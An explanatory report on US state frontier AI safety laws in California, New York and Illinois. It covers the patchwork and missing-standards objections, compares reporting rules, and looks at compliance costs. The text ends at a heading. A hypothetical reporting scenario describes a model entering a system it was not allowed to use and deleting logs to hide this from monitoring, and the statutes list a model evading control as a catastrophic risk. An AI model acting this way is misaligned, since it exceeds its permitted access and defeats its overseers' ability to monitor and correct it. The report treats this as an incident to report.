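# Two objections to state AI safety laws: conflicting state rules and missing technical standards

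## What are the two objections, and which laws are they made against?

State AI safety laws in the United States place duties on the companies building the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025. Congress has passed no equivalent. The three laws mainly require developers to publish how they deal with the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents. Illinois also requires an outside audit every year.

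Opponents of these laws make two practical objections. The first is that states will create a patchwork of laws on the same subject with different requirements, so a company active nationwide must meet several at once. The second is that the laws rely on technical standards, tests and auditors that do not exist yet. People who make these objections do not necessarily think AI is harmless. The member of Congress who pressed the standards objection in 2024 wrote that she firmly supported AI governance, and OpenAI, which raised the patchwork objection early, said it wanted federal rules instead of state ones.

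States may legislate for the safety of their residents unless federal law overrides their rules, which is called preemption. State politicians say they are using this power because Congress has not acted. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law in the state senate, said, "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). California's legislators gave a second reason for their law. They found that the big developers already published safety documents voluntarily, but that some did not report enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

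These laws apply to developers that do business in the state, wherever their offices are, and no large AI company is likely to stop doing business in California. One state's law can therefore affect developers everywhere, and a developer may have to follow several states' laws at once.

### The terms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines most of the terms used here. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A large frontier developer is a company that builds such models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies have the heaviest duties.

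The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that anyone could have found elsewhere in much the same form does not count. Each large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*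 repeats the definitions almost word for word.

None of this specifies how a developer can find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon. That requires a technical standard, a written specification of a process, measurement or level of performance against which someone can check a product or organisation. The most important check here is the capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous. A standard for such a test might specify which tasks to set, how hard the tester must try to draw out the ability, and what score should stop a release. In the United States, much of the work on such standards falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency in the Commerce Department. In 2024 NIST housed the US AI Safety Institute, which has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

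### The four bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause catastrophic harm and take reasonable steps to prevent it. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, the bill would also have made developers liable for catastrophic harms and subject to oversight by a new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models. Both chambers passed the bill easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

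Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The law relies mostly on disclosure, and companies face civil penalties if they fail to publish or report what it requires, or if they break their own frameworks.

New York was next. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, with its own wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Hochul had proposed replacing the whole text with California's wording, and legislators then won back some additions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended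 version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It follows the same model and adds a yearly audit. Some duties begin in 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin in 2028. California has also enacted SB 813. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes it as a framework for independent assessments of AI risk.

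Lawyers reading the Illinois law in the same month disagreed about what the three states had created. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the states had "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), described the law as adding to "an emerging patchwork". They disagreed partly because the first judgement covers only frontier safety laws, while the second covers state AI laws of every kind, which are much more numerous and varied.

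### The standards objection: Lofgren and Wiener

Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, was the senior member of her party on the House science committee in 2024. On 7 August she wrote to Wiener opposing SB 1047 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She explained that she rarely commented on state legislation and had not expected this bill to move so fast.

She argued that the science of AI safety "is still in its infancy" and that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were "significantly underdeveloped". In her view, the bill required companies to follow voluntary guidance from industry and NIST that "does not yet exist", and based liability on that guidance. There were also, she said, no standardised evaluations that a developer could use to confirm with confidence that a system could cause a "critical harm", the bill's term for the disasters it aimed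 to prevent. She concluded that such a law was unlikely to protect the public and urged the legislature to put it aside for further study. She also complained, among other things, that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models openly and that it neglected present harms such as discrimination and misinformation.

Wiener replied on 11 August. He conceded that NIST had not issued final guidance, but noted that in July it had published a detailed draft on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The leading developers had also promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, first to the White House and then at an international summit in Seoul that year. He said the bill asked them to do what they had already promised. He also argued that because the bill referred to NIST guidance and industry best practice without fixing their content, its requirements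 could change as the field developed. Finally, he argued that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything.

Lofgren and Wiener each had a point, but they were partly addressing different questions. Lofgren had complained that both guidance and tests were missing. The NIST draft was a fair answer on guidance, though a draft is a weak basis for liability. It did little about the lack of tests, because a document on good practice does not give developers a dependable measurement. The promises made in Seoul show that companies were willing to run evaluations, not that the evaluations worked. Wiener's last argument is his strongest, but it answers a demand for complete clarity, when Lofgren had asked only for more study. The two sides still disagree about how much clarity is enough and whether a law can help produce it.

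The legislature amended the bill heavily in the following days. In a letter of 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, welcomed the changes but repeated the standards objection in nearly the same words (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They added that AI safety researchers disagreed about the scope, categories and definitions of their own field. They also objected to the state legislating at all. Both had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal preemption, they wrote, but here they thought the federal interest was large enough for the state to defer to Congress. One reason they gave was that a developer barred from releasing a model openly in California could release it from another state, and Californians would download it anyway.

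### The patchwork objection: from OpenAI's letter to the White House

Two days later, on 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter whose main argument was against state action. It called for federal policies "rather than a patchwork of state laws". Most of the reasoning concerned national security. The company argued that weapons risks should be left to federal agencies, which have the expertise, and that states would dilute this expertise by competing with the federal government for scarce specialists. OpenAI was content for states to legislate on bias in hiring and on deepfakes.

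Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to who would regulate and said very little about what the bill would require of developers. No state had enacted a frontier AI law by August 2024, so OpenAI could not point to an existing conflict between state laws and was only predicting a patchwork.

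Newsom's veto five weeks later gave the two objections only limited support. Newsom (2024) took the opposite view on the patchwork, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He was closer to Lofgren on standards, writing that any such approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science" and noting that the US AI Safety Institute was still developing its guidance. But he never claimed that the bill depended on standards that did not yet exist, and he rejected waiting for a major catastrophe before acting. His main complaint was that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which still picks out models by computing power and developers by revenue, so that complaint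 was no longer decisive.

OpenAI raised the issue again on 13 March 2025, when it responded to a White House request for advice on a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, asked for "relief from the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" in the states. Under his proposal, companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. The partnership would also coordinate the development of technical standards for evaluating those models, so Lehane was assuming that more standards were needed. He acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

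The figure of 781 includes all bills related to AI, not only those about frontier models, and most bills never become law. The one frontier measure Lehane gave as an example, SB 1047, had failed almost six months earlier. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that several businesses and trade groups had, like OpenAI, asked the White House for a single federal law, often citing the same figure.

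Later that month the lawyer Oliver Roberts set out the objection more fully in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). He argued that AI companies could face 50 different safety standards, each with its own reporting requirements and agency, which would raise costs and hold back investment. California, home to the leading companies, "could effectively dictate AI policy for the rest of the country". Roberts also repeated Lofgren's objection, criticising SB 1047 for basing liability on "ambiguous and underdeveloped testing standards".

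President Donald Trump took up the argument on 11 December 2025, when he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a light national standard. The aim was to avoid "50 discordant State ones", a phrase quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). One state had enacted a frontier safety law by that date, and New York became the second eight days later.

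OpenAI had softened its position by 2026. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told an Illinois senate committee in April that the company still preferred federal leadership but saw a place for Illinois, California and New York in "advancing aligned frameworks". Dougherty reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. The trade group TechNet objected to the lack of standards. Its representative Ninia Linero told legislators in May that the audit rule would have private firms making "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards or certifications.

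### What each objection claims

Each objection combines several claims, and the people who make it switch between them. Different evidence would settle different claims, and some could be true while others are false.

| Objection | Claim | What would bear it out |
|---|---|---|
| Patchwork | There are too many laws | A large number of enacted laws, as opposed to bills, that bind frontier developers |
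| Patchwork | The laws contradict each other | Two provisions that a developer cannot obey at the same time |
| Patchwork | Developers pay twice for the same safety | Substantial extra spending on the second and third state after complying with the first |
| Patchwork | One state governs the nation | Developers changing what they do everywhere to satisfy a single legislature |
| Standards | Nobody has written any | No published document on how to assess or manage these risks |
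| Standards | None is precise enough | Competent readers of the same standard reaching opposite verdicts on the same developer |
| Standards | The tests are unreliable | Evaluations that miss dangerous abilities or report ones that are not there |
| Standards | No one is qualified to audit | Too few outside bodies with the skill, access and independence to do the job |

Some of the patchwork claims conflict. Within a few sentences, Roberts claimed both that California dictates policy for the country and that developers face 50 different rules. If California dictates national policy, developers face one rule rather than 50, and the complaint is about who wrote it. The claim about duplicated cost is the hardest to dismiss in advance, because rules can duplicate costs without contradicting each other, as when three agencies ask for the same facts on three different forms.

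Of the objections about standards, the claim that none have been written is the easiest to refute and the least important. Existing standards can be too vague for a developer to apply, and a precise test can still measure the wrong thing. Lofgren's letter was mainly about missing guidance and unreliable tests, while TechNet's testimony was about precision and auditors. A reply to one of these complaints can leave the others unanswered, as Wiener's did. How much each complaint matters also depends on the law, because a developer can't meet a required standard that doesn't exist but may still be able to publish its own plan.

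### The argument in December 2026

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, made both objections at a panel on federal preemption in Washington on 1 December 2026. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that he warned of states setting different requirements and defining AI products differently. He said smaller businesses would suffer most, and some services might withdraw from states where compliance became too hard. He did not ask for preemption as an end in itself, saying, "The real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?"

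His example of a conflict came from online safety, where laws require a website to verify its users' ages but limit the personal information it may collect to do so. That conflict is real, but the frontier laws don't create it. The worry about small businesses also doesn't apply well to these laws, because their heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue.

The other panellists disagreed with him about the remedy. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy" and plans to reintroduce his own bill on safety protocols and incident reports. But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep deepfakes, fraud and children's safety for the states. OpenAI proposed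 a similar division in 2024.

On standards, Schruers said lawmakers must first decide what an AI audit would measure and what it would measure companies against. He suggested turning to established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Illinois has already decided part of this, since auditors there will check whether a developer has met the statute's requirements, including that it follow its own published framework. When Pritzker signed the law, Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape it, pointed out that a developer can follow its framework fully, have an auditor confirm it, and still release something dangerous.

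## How far do the state frontier safety laws differ from one another?

State legislators introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states in 2026, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. Only three states have a frontier safety law. The numbers differ mostly because of what people count as an AI bill and because few bills pass.

MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for clients, reported in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) that states had enacted 136 of 1,136 AI-related bills by late November that year. Its broad definition of "AI-related" includes study committees, budget items, driverless cars and facial recognition. It also counts New York's paired bills, one for each chamber, as two when introduced but one when passed, so the 1,136 figure overstates the number of separate proposals. Of the 136 laws, 65 dealt with deepfakes,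 19 restricted only the government's own use of AI, and just 26 put duties on private companies that build or use AI systems. By the end of the year, the totals had risen to 1,208 bills and 144 laws, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

Other trackers get different totals for the same year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only bills that could affect private AI companies and found 210, 20 of which had passed. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 159 AI laws in 2025 and another 109 in the first half of 2026, from 29 states.

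*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, sorted 276 AI-related state laws enacted between 2023 and 2025 by subject. The laws came from public databases, and those on automated vehicles were excluded. Thirty-three of the laws (about 12%), from 12 states, had rules specifically for developers, deployers, or both. Deployers are organisations that use AI systems, such as hospitals or employers. People on the other side of the argument often cite the think tank for the claim that only about 12% of state AI laws target developers, but that figure includes laws on deployers, so the share aimed at developers alone must be smaller. The memo also gives 12% as the share of 2025 bills that became law (136 of 1,136).

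Hayden was answering David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who had complained of fifty states "going in fifty different directions". The count is a good answer to the claim that there are too many laws, but a weaker one to the claim that they conflict. Hayden infers a consensus from the subjects the laws cover, and two laws on the same subject can require quite different things.

### Other state laws that bind the same companies

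A company such as OpenAI or Google trains models and sells products that run on them, so it has to follow many state laws that have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

Chatbot laws are the largest group. Brennen counts 14 that states enacted in the first half of 2026, mostly modelled on laws that California and New York passed the year before. These require warnings that the chatbot is not human, and measures to deal with self-harm and with sexual content involving minors. Republican-backed bills more often include strong age checks, Oregon lets individuals sue, and Georgia does not exempt chatbots inside other products. Tennessee went furthest. Engine says the state's law makes it a felony to knowingly train an AI system to simulate human conversation or give emotional support, and lets a court order the developer to retrain the model. On that description, Tennessee criminalizes something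 that California allows with a warning, though Engine opposes the law and courts may read it more narrowly.

Disclosure laws also apply to developers directly. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish general information about their training data, and a federal court declined to block the law when a major developer challenged it. A separate California law requires developers to offer a tool that detects whether their system produced a piece of content. From 2027, platforms that host generative AI systems may not knowingly offer systems that omit the hidden markers California requires in AI-made content. New York has been considering a training-data bill nearly identical to California's law, and several states have taken up bills on marking AI-made content.

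Laws on hiring mostly bind employers. Illinois, for example, prohibits employers who use predictive software from discriminating against applicants. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk decisions would have put a duty of care on developers as well, but in May 2026, before it took effect, the state replaced it with lighter rules on notice and disclosure.

The patchwork objection is strongest when applied to everything a large AI company must do across all the states. A full list of those requirements would be long and inconsistent, but repealing every frontier safety law would remove only three items from it.

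### The three laws side by side

The table compares California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), the 2026 text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's SB 315 as the General Assembly passed it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same as California |
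| Firms with the heaviest duties | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind | Same | Same |
| Framework contents | Ten topics | Same ten topics, "in detail" | Same ten topics |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
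| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation, anonymous internal channel, legal fees for employees who sue and win | No provision | Ban on retaliation, anonymous internal channel |
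| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration and fees | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General; the Financial Services office for registration | Attorney General; the emergency management agency for registration |
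| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

All three laws list the same ten framework topics in the same order and in almost the same words. Each large developer must explain, for example, how it sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) California and Illinois require a description of how the developer "approaches" these topics, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how it "handles" them. A framework written to New York's wording should also satisfy the other two laws.

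All three laws also put lighter duties on companies that train a frontier model but earn less than $500 million a year. These companies must publish basic facts about each new model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that reports late does not face the million-dollar fines.

Engine worries that rules for the biggest models will still affect startups that build on them, which could happen if developers pass on costs or restrict access. But these laws place no duties on the startups themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that in New York, a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model is not a frontier developer.

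Few companies are involved. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found only three models with a public estimate above 10^26 operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That is probably an undercount, because developers rarely publish the figure and outsiders have to estimate it. Even on a generous estimate, the companies involved would be large ones with legal departments.

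Illinois borrowed from both earlier laws. Its whistleblower section closely follows California's, while its 72-hour deadline, registration rule and higher penalties match New York's. It added the audit and some smaller requirements, such as having developers publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. A developer that does everything Illinois requires has therefore done most of the substantive work for the other two states.

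### One incident, three states

Suppose that on the morning of Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer at a large developer notices gaps in the logs of a frontier model the company uses for its own programming. By 5 p.m. on Tuesday, the safety team has good reason to believe that the model entered a system it was not allowed to use, then deleted the log entries to hide this from the company's monitoring. Nobody was testing the model for this behaviour, and the team thinks the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. All three states would class this as a critical safety incident, even though nobody has been hurt. At 5 p.m. on Thursday, a company committee formally confirms the finding.

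The deadline in Illinois is 5 p.m. on Friday, 72 hours after the team had grounds for a reasonable belief. In New York it is 5 p.m. on either Friday or Sunday, because the statute counts from a reasonable belief "or" a formal determination without making clear which applies. A careful company would use the earlier deadline. In California the company has 15 days from discovering the incident, so until 16 or 17 March, depending on whether finding the gaps in the logs or explaining them counts as the discovery.

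The company has to send its report to four offices, since Illinois requires it to inform both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The contents hardly differ, because each state's reporting channel must cover the same four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The company could write one page on Friday morning and send it to all four offices. If it learned more later, it could file an amended report in every state. All three laws exempt these reports from public-records requests.

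If the team found on Tuesday that the model had got into the controls of a hospital's ventilators, all three states would require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction, within 24 hours. None of the statutes clearly allows this warning to replace the ordinary report, so the company should send both.

If it sent nothing, the Attorney General in each of the three states could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, or up to $3 million in total.

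CSIS noted that some rules on data breaches and on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure also use the 72-hour deadline, so large technology companies have probably dealt with it before. CSIS listed Illinois among the states with a 15-day deadline, but the enacted text sets 72 hours.

### Can a developer simply follow the strictest rule?

A company can handle most of the differences by following the strictest rule everywhere. If it reports every incident within 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day deadline. It can write its framework in the detail New York requires, publish machine-readable summaries, and give staff in every state the whistleblower channel that California and Illinois require. A company knows less after three days than after fifteen, so an early report may describe an incident wrongly. However, the laws permit corrections, and their ban on misleading statements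 exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Some duties are separate tasks rather than stricter versions of the same one. Registering in New York does not count as registering in Illinois, and each of those states charges large developers a share of the cost of running its law. All three states require developers to submit a summary of the risks from internal use of frontier models every three months, unless they arrange another reasonable schedule, and each state has its own recipient. Only Illinois requires an audit. These duties do create duplication, but how much time and money they add up to is a separate question.

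No duty in the three laws requires a developer to break another. A conflict would be most likely over publication, since one state might require a company to disclose what another required it to keep secret. All three laws address this by letting developers redact whatever they must withhold to comply with any federal or state law, or to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

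Disagreement between regulators is more likely. Officials in California and New York may judge differently whether a model's deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk." A developer can protect itself by reporting any incident that either official might want to know about. It has less protection against disagreement over whether it followed its own framework, because two Attorneys General could interpret the same published promise differently, and one of them could sue.

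### Why the laws are so alike

Legislators copied other states' frontier safety laws. The clearest sign is the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), a bill that never passed. Introduced as HB 4799 some months before SB 315 became law, it used the full title of California's statute and proposed a public computing cluster named ILCompute. California's statute has a section on a similar cluster named CalCompute.

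New York moved the furthest to match California. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and some cheaper ones derived from larger models by a technique called distillation. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, penalties could have reached $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

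After their deal with Governor Hochul, legislators introduced the replacement on 6 January 2026 and passed it on 11 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement repealed the entire original article and adopted California's thresholds, definitions and framework topics. It dropped the release ban and cut the penalties to a tenth of their original size. It kept New York's 72-hour deadline and also provided for registration, fees and an office that can make rules. Legislators reused some of California's findings, including the one about inconsistent safety reporting.

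CSIS found the same pattern when it compared nine frameworks: the three state laws, California's vetoed SB 1047, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies' 2024 Seoul commitments, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine included a safety framework, risk assessment, steps to reduce risk, and publication. They differed more in which models and harms they covered. For instance, the EU's heaviest duties start at a tenth of the American computing threshold, and its rules also cover violations of fundamental rights.

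CSIS says the rules are similar partly because the same few companies, researchers and campaign groups took part in most of the negotiations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then helped to lead the drafting of the European code. CSIS also suggests that once California had passed a version that the industry could accept, other states had a safe text to adopt. In the process, bills lost their most contested provisions, including rules on shutting models down and, everywhere except Illinois and the Michigan bill, mandatory outside evaluation. CSIS describes what remains as a minimum common denominator. The laws are similar partly because they require little beyond what leading developers were already doing.

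### Federal-equivalence clauses

All three laws also contain a clause that could bring them into line with a future federal rule. The state office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal document and does so, the state treats it as having met the corresponding state duty. If it makes that declaration and then fails to follow the document, it violates state law.

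In California and New York, the clause covers only incident reporting. Developers would still have to meet those states' other requirements, and New York would still require them to send it a copy of each incident report at the same time as they send it to federal authorities. The Illinois clause can cover the entire law, but only if the federal document also requires independent audits on terms at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

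If Congress passed an incident-reporting law with no audit requirement, a developer could use it in California and New York but, because of this last condition, not in Illinois. An official guidance document might be enough in the first two states, since their clauses accept one that merely "states" suitable standards. It would be unlikely to qualify in Illinois, where the document must require audits, because guidance does not normally require anything.

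Another Illinois bill would have gone further towards a single rule. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer could have met the state's requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The bill would also have limited developers' liability for critical harms. Illinois instead chose SB 315, which has a stricter test.

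### What could pull the laws apart

Under the statute, New York's office can write its own rules and may consider further requirements, such as extra information after an incident. If it uses that power, developers will face duties in New York that neither California nor Illinois has enacted. The states' definitions could also diverge. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update terms such as "frontier model". If California's legislators raised the computing threshold and the other two states did not change theirs, the three laws would cover different models for the first time.

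Bills in other states vary. The Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, follows California closely, with the same thresholds, the same 15-day deadline and no mandatory audit, so it would add little beyond another office for developers to report to. As CSIS described it in June 2026, Michigan's HB 4668 would cover models that cost more than $5 million in computing to develop, if the company had spent more than $100 million on models in the previous year. It would require outside audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. Its cost test seems designed to catch cheap but capable models like the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, and it could cover companies that none of the existing laws reach. CSIS thought the bill was far from passing and might lose these features before it did, as New York's did. In Utah, Representative Fiefia's bill is still only a plan.

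States can also adopt only part of the model. Brennen reported that Connecticut passed protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers in 2026 without requiring risk assessments, incident reports or audits. A developer that already complies with California's whistleblower rules should find little new in Connecticut's.

### A national standard or a patchwork?

Law firms that read the Illinois statute in July 2026 focused on different features. Davis Wright Tremaine judged that the states had set a national standard because three large states had laws with the same definitions, thresholds and basic structure. A company publishes a single framework on its website, so a framework that satisfies all three states is in effect the company's policy for the whole country. Levi and colleagues gave more weight to what Illinois had added, above all the audit, and to the growing number of state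 AI laws in general.

Lawyers who advise other kinds of clients have more reason to call state AI laws a patchwork. In its *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026), Epstein Becker Green told readers to plan for "50 different regulatory frameworks". The firm tracks employment and health care laws along with general AI laws, so its advice is useful to a hospital group or a national employer but has little bearing on a company that needs to know how to report a dangerous model.

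On the frontier laws alone, Davis Wright Tremaine has the stronger argument. Even Engine, which says a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations, describes the frontier rules as converging on a template. OpenAI takes a similar view, and endorsed the Illinois bill as a kind of "reverse federalism" in which a few large states set the rule for everyone else. But only California's law was in force in December 2026, and until New York and Illinois begin to apply theirs, the three states agree only in the text of their laws.

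## What does it cost a developer to comply with several state laws?

The estimates most relevant to frontier safety laws suggest that compliance would cost each developer hundreds of thousands of dollars in the first year, or a few million under fairly pessimistic assumptions. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford that. But the estimates are weak because they come mainly from language models and from officials' estimates for other rules. They also cover only the hours spent on paperwork, leaving out product delays and legal risk.

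### Estimates of the hours

For *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (June 2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used leading language models to estimate from the text of New York's RAISE Act bill how many hours a frontier model company would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the first year's work would require roughly half to one and a half full-time employees. At $300 an hour, that work would cost $321,000 to $843,000.

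Rinehart estimated the cost of a different law from the one New York now has. The bill he described required regular outside audits and banned the release of unreasonably risky models. The 2026 text does neither, but it includes registration and a charge to fund the state's new office, which legislators added late, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. His figures are probably too high for the paperwork, and they omit the charge.

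Using language models to estimate compliance costs is a bigger problem, because they have no access to a developer's payroll. One model-generated estimate, the anonymous and unverified *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, allows 400 to 600 hours just for developing a safety protocol, though a company that already has one would need far fewer. Rinehart took the wide spread of answers as a sign that the law's costs were unpredictable, but language models might disagree just as much about a law whose costs are well known.

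Rinehart had tried the method on other rules three months earlier, in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and compared their answers with official figures. For a California rule on privacy risk assessments, the state's economists had estimated 120 hours per firm in the first year. Claude's and Grok's estimates ranged from 400 to 580 hours, and ChatGPT's from 90 to 250. Rinehart concluded that official estimates tend to be too low, but he had no record of what firms had spent to check either set against, and some of ChatGPT's estimates were below the official ones. He called all the estimates "heroic" and offered the language models' answers as a gut check.

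The same article covers a federal proposal that resembles the state laws more closely. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring companies with the most advanced models or computing clusters to report to it quarterly and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total and expected it to apply to between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart divided the total by 15 to get 333 hours per company. With only five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each.

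Three trade groups told the bureau that its total was much too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company, though the rule was unlikely to cover her own firm. Official estimates of paperwork have a poor record, with errors in both directions. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

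The cost figures that California's legislature published for SB 53 cover only state spending. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), the state's Department of Justice expected to need $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly for eight staff. The committee was analysing a July draft that sent incident reports to the Attorney General and required audits from 2030. By September, legislators had moved the reports to the Office of Emergency Services and dropped the audits, but the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) repeated the outdated figures.

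### Work that developers already do

Supporters of the laws say they add little cost because the leading companies already do most of what the laws require. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in a letter reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), writing that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The company cited its own published safety policy and similar approaches at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The bill's sponsors called the new duties "minimal" compared with this voluntary work. The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, judged that even New York's tougher 2025 bill was "bending over backwards to avoid imposing substantial costs".

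All of these people wanted the laws or thought well of them, and Anthropic gave no dollar figure. But anyone can check part of the claim, because the companies publish their frameworks and their system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. California and New York both require a transparency report at release, and both accept a system card as that report if it has the required information. A developer that already writes system cards may have to add a few items, but it doesn't have to write a second document.

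Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities may be expensive, but a law adds to that expense only if the developer would otherwise test less. At present, the clearest added costs are administrative, such as registration and the quarterly risk summaries.

The extra cost could grow. Anthropic warned that without SB 53, competition might push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure work. If that happened, the law would stop a company from saving money by publishing less, and the lost savings would be a cost of the law. Supporters would say the law is meant to prevent such cuts.

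### One common cost or many separate ones

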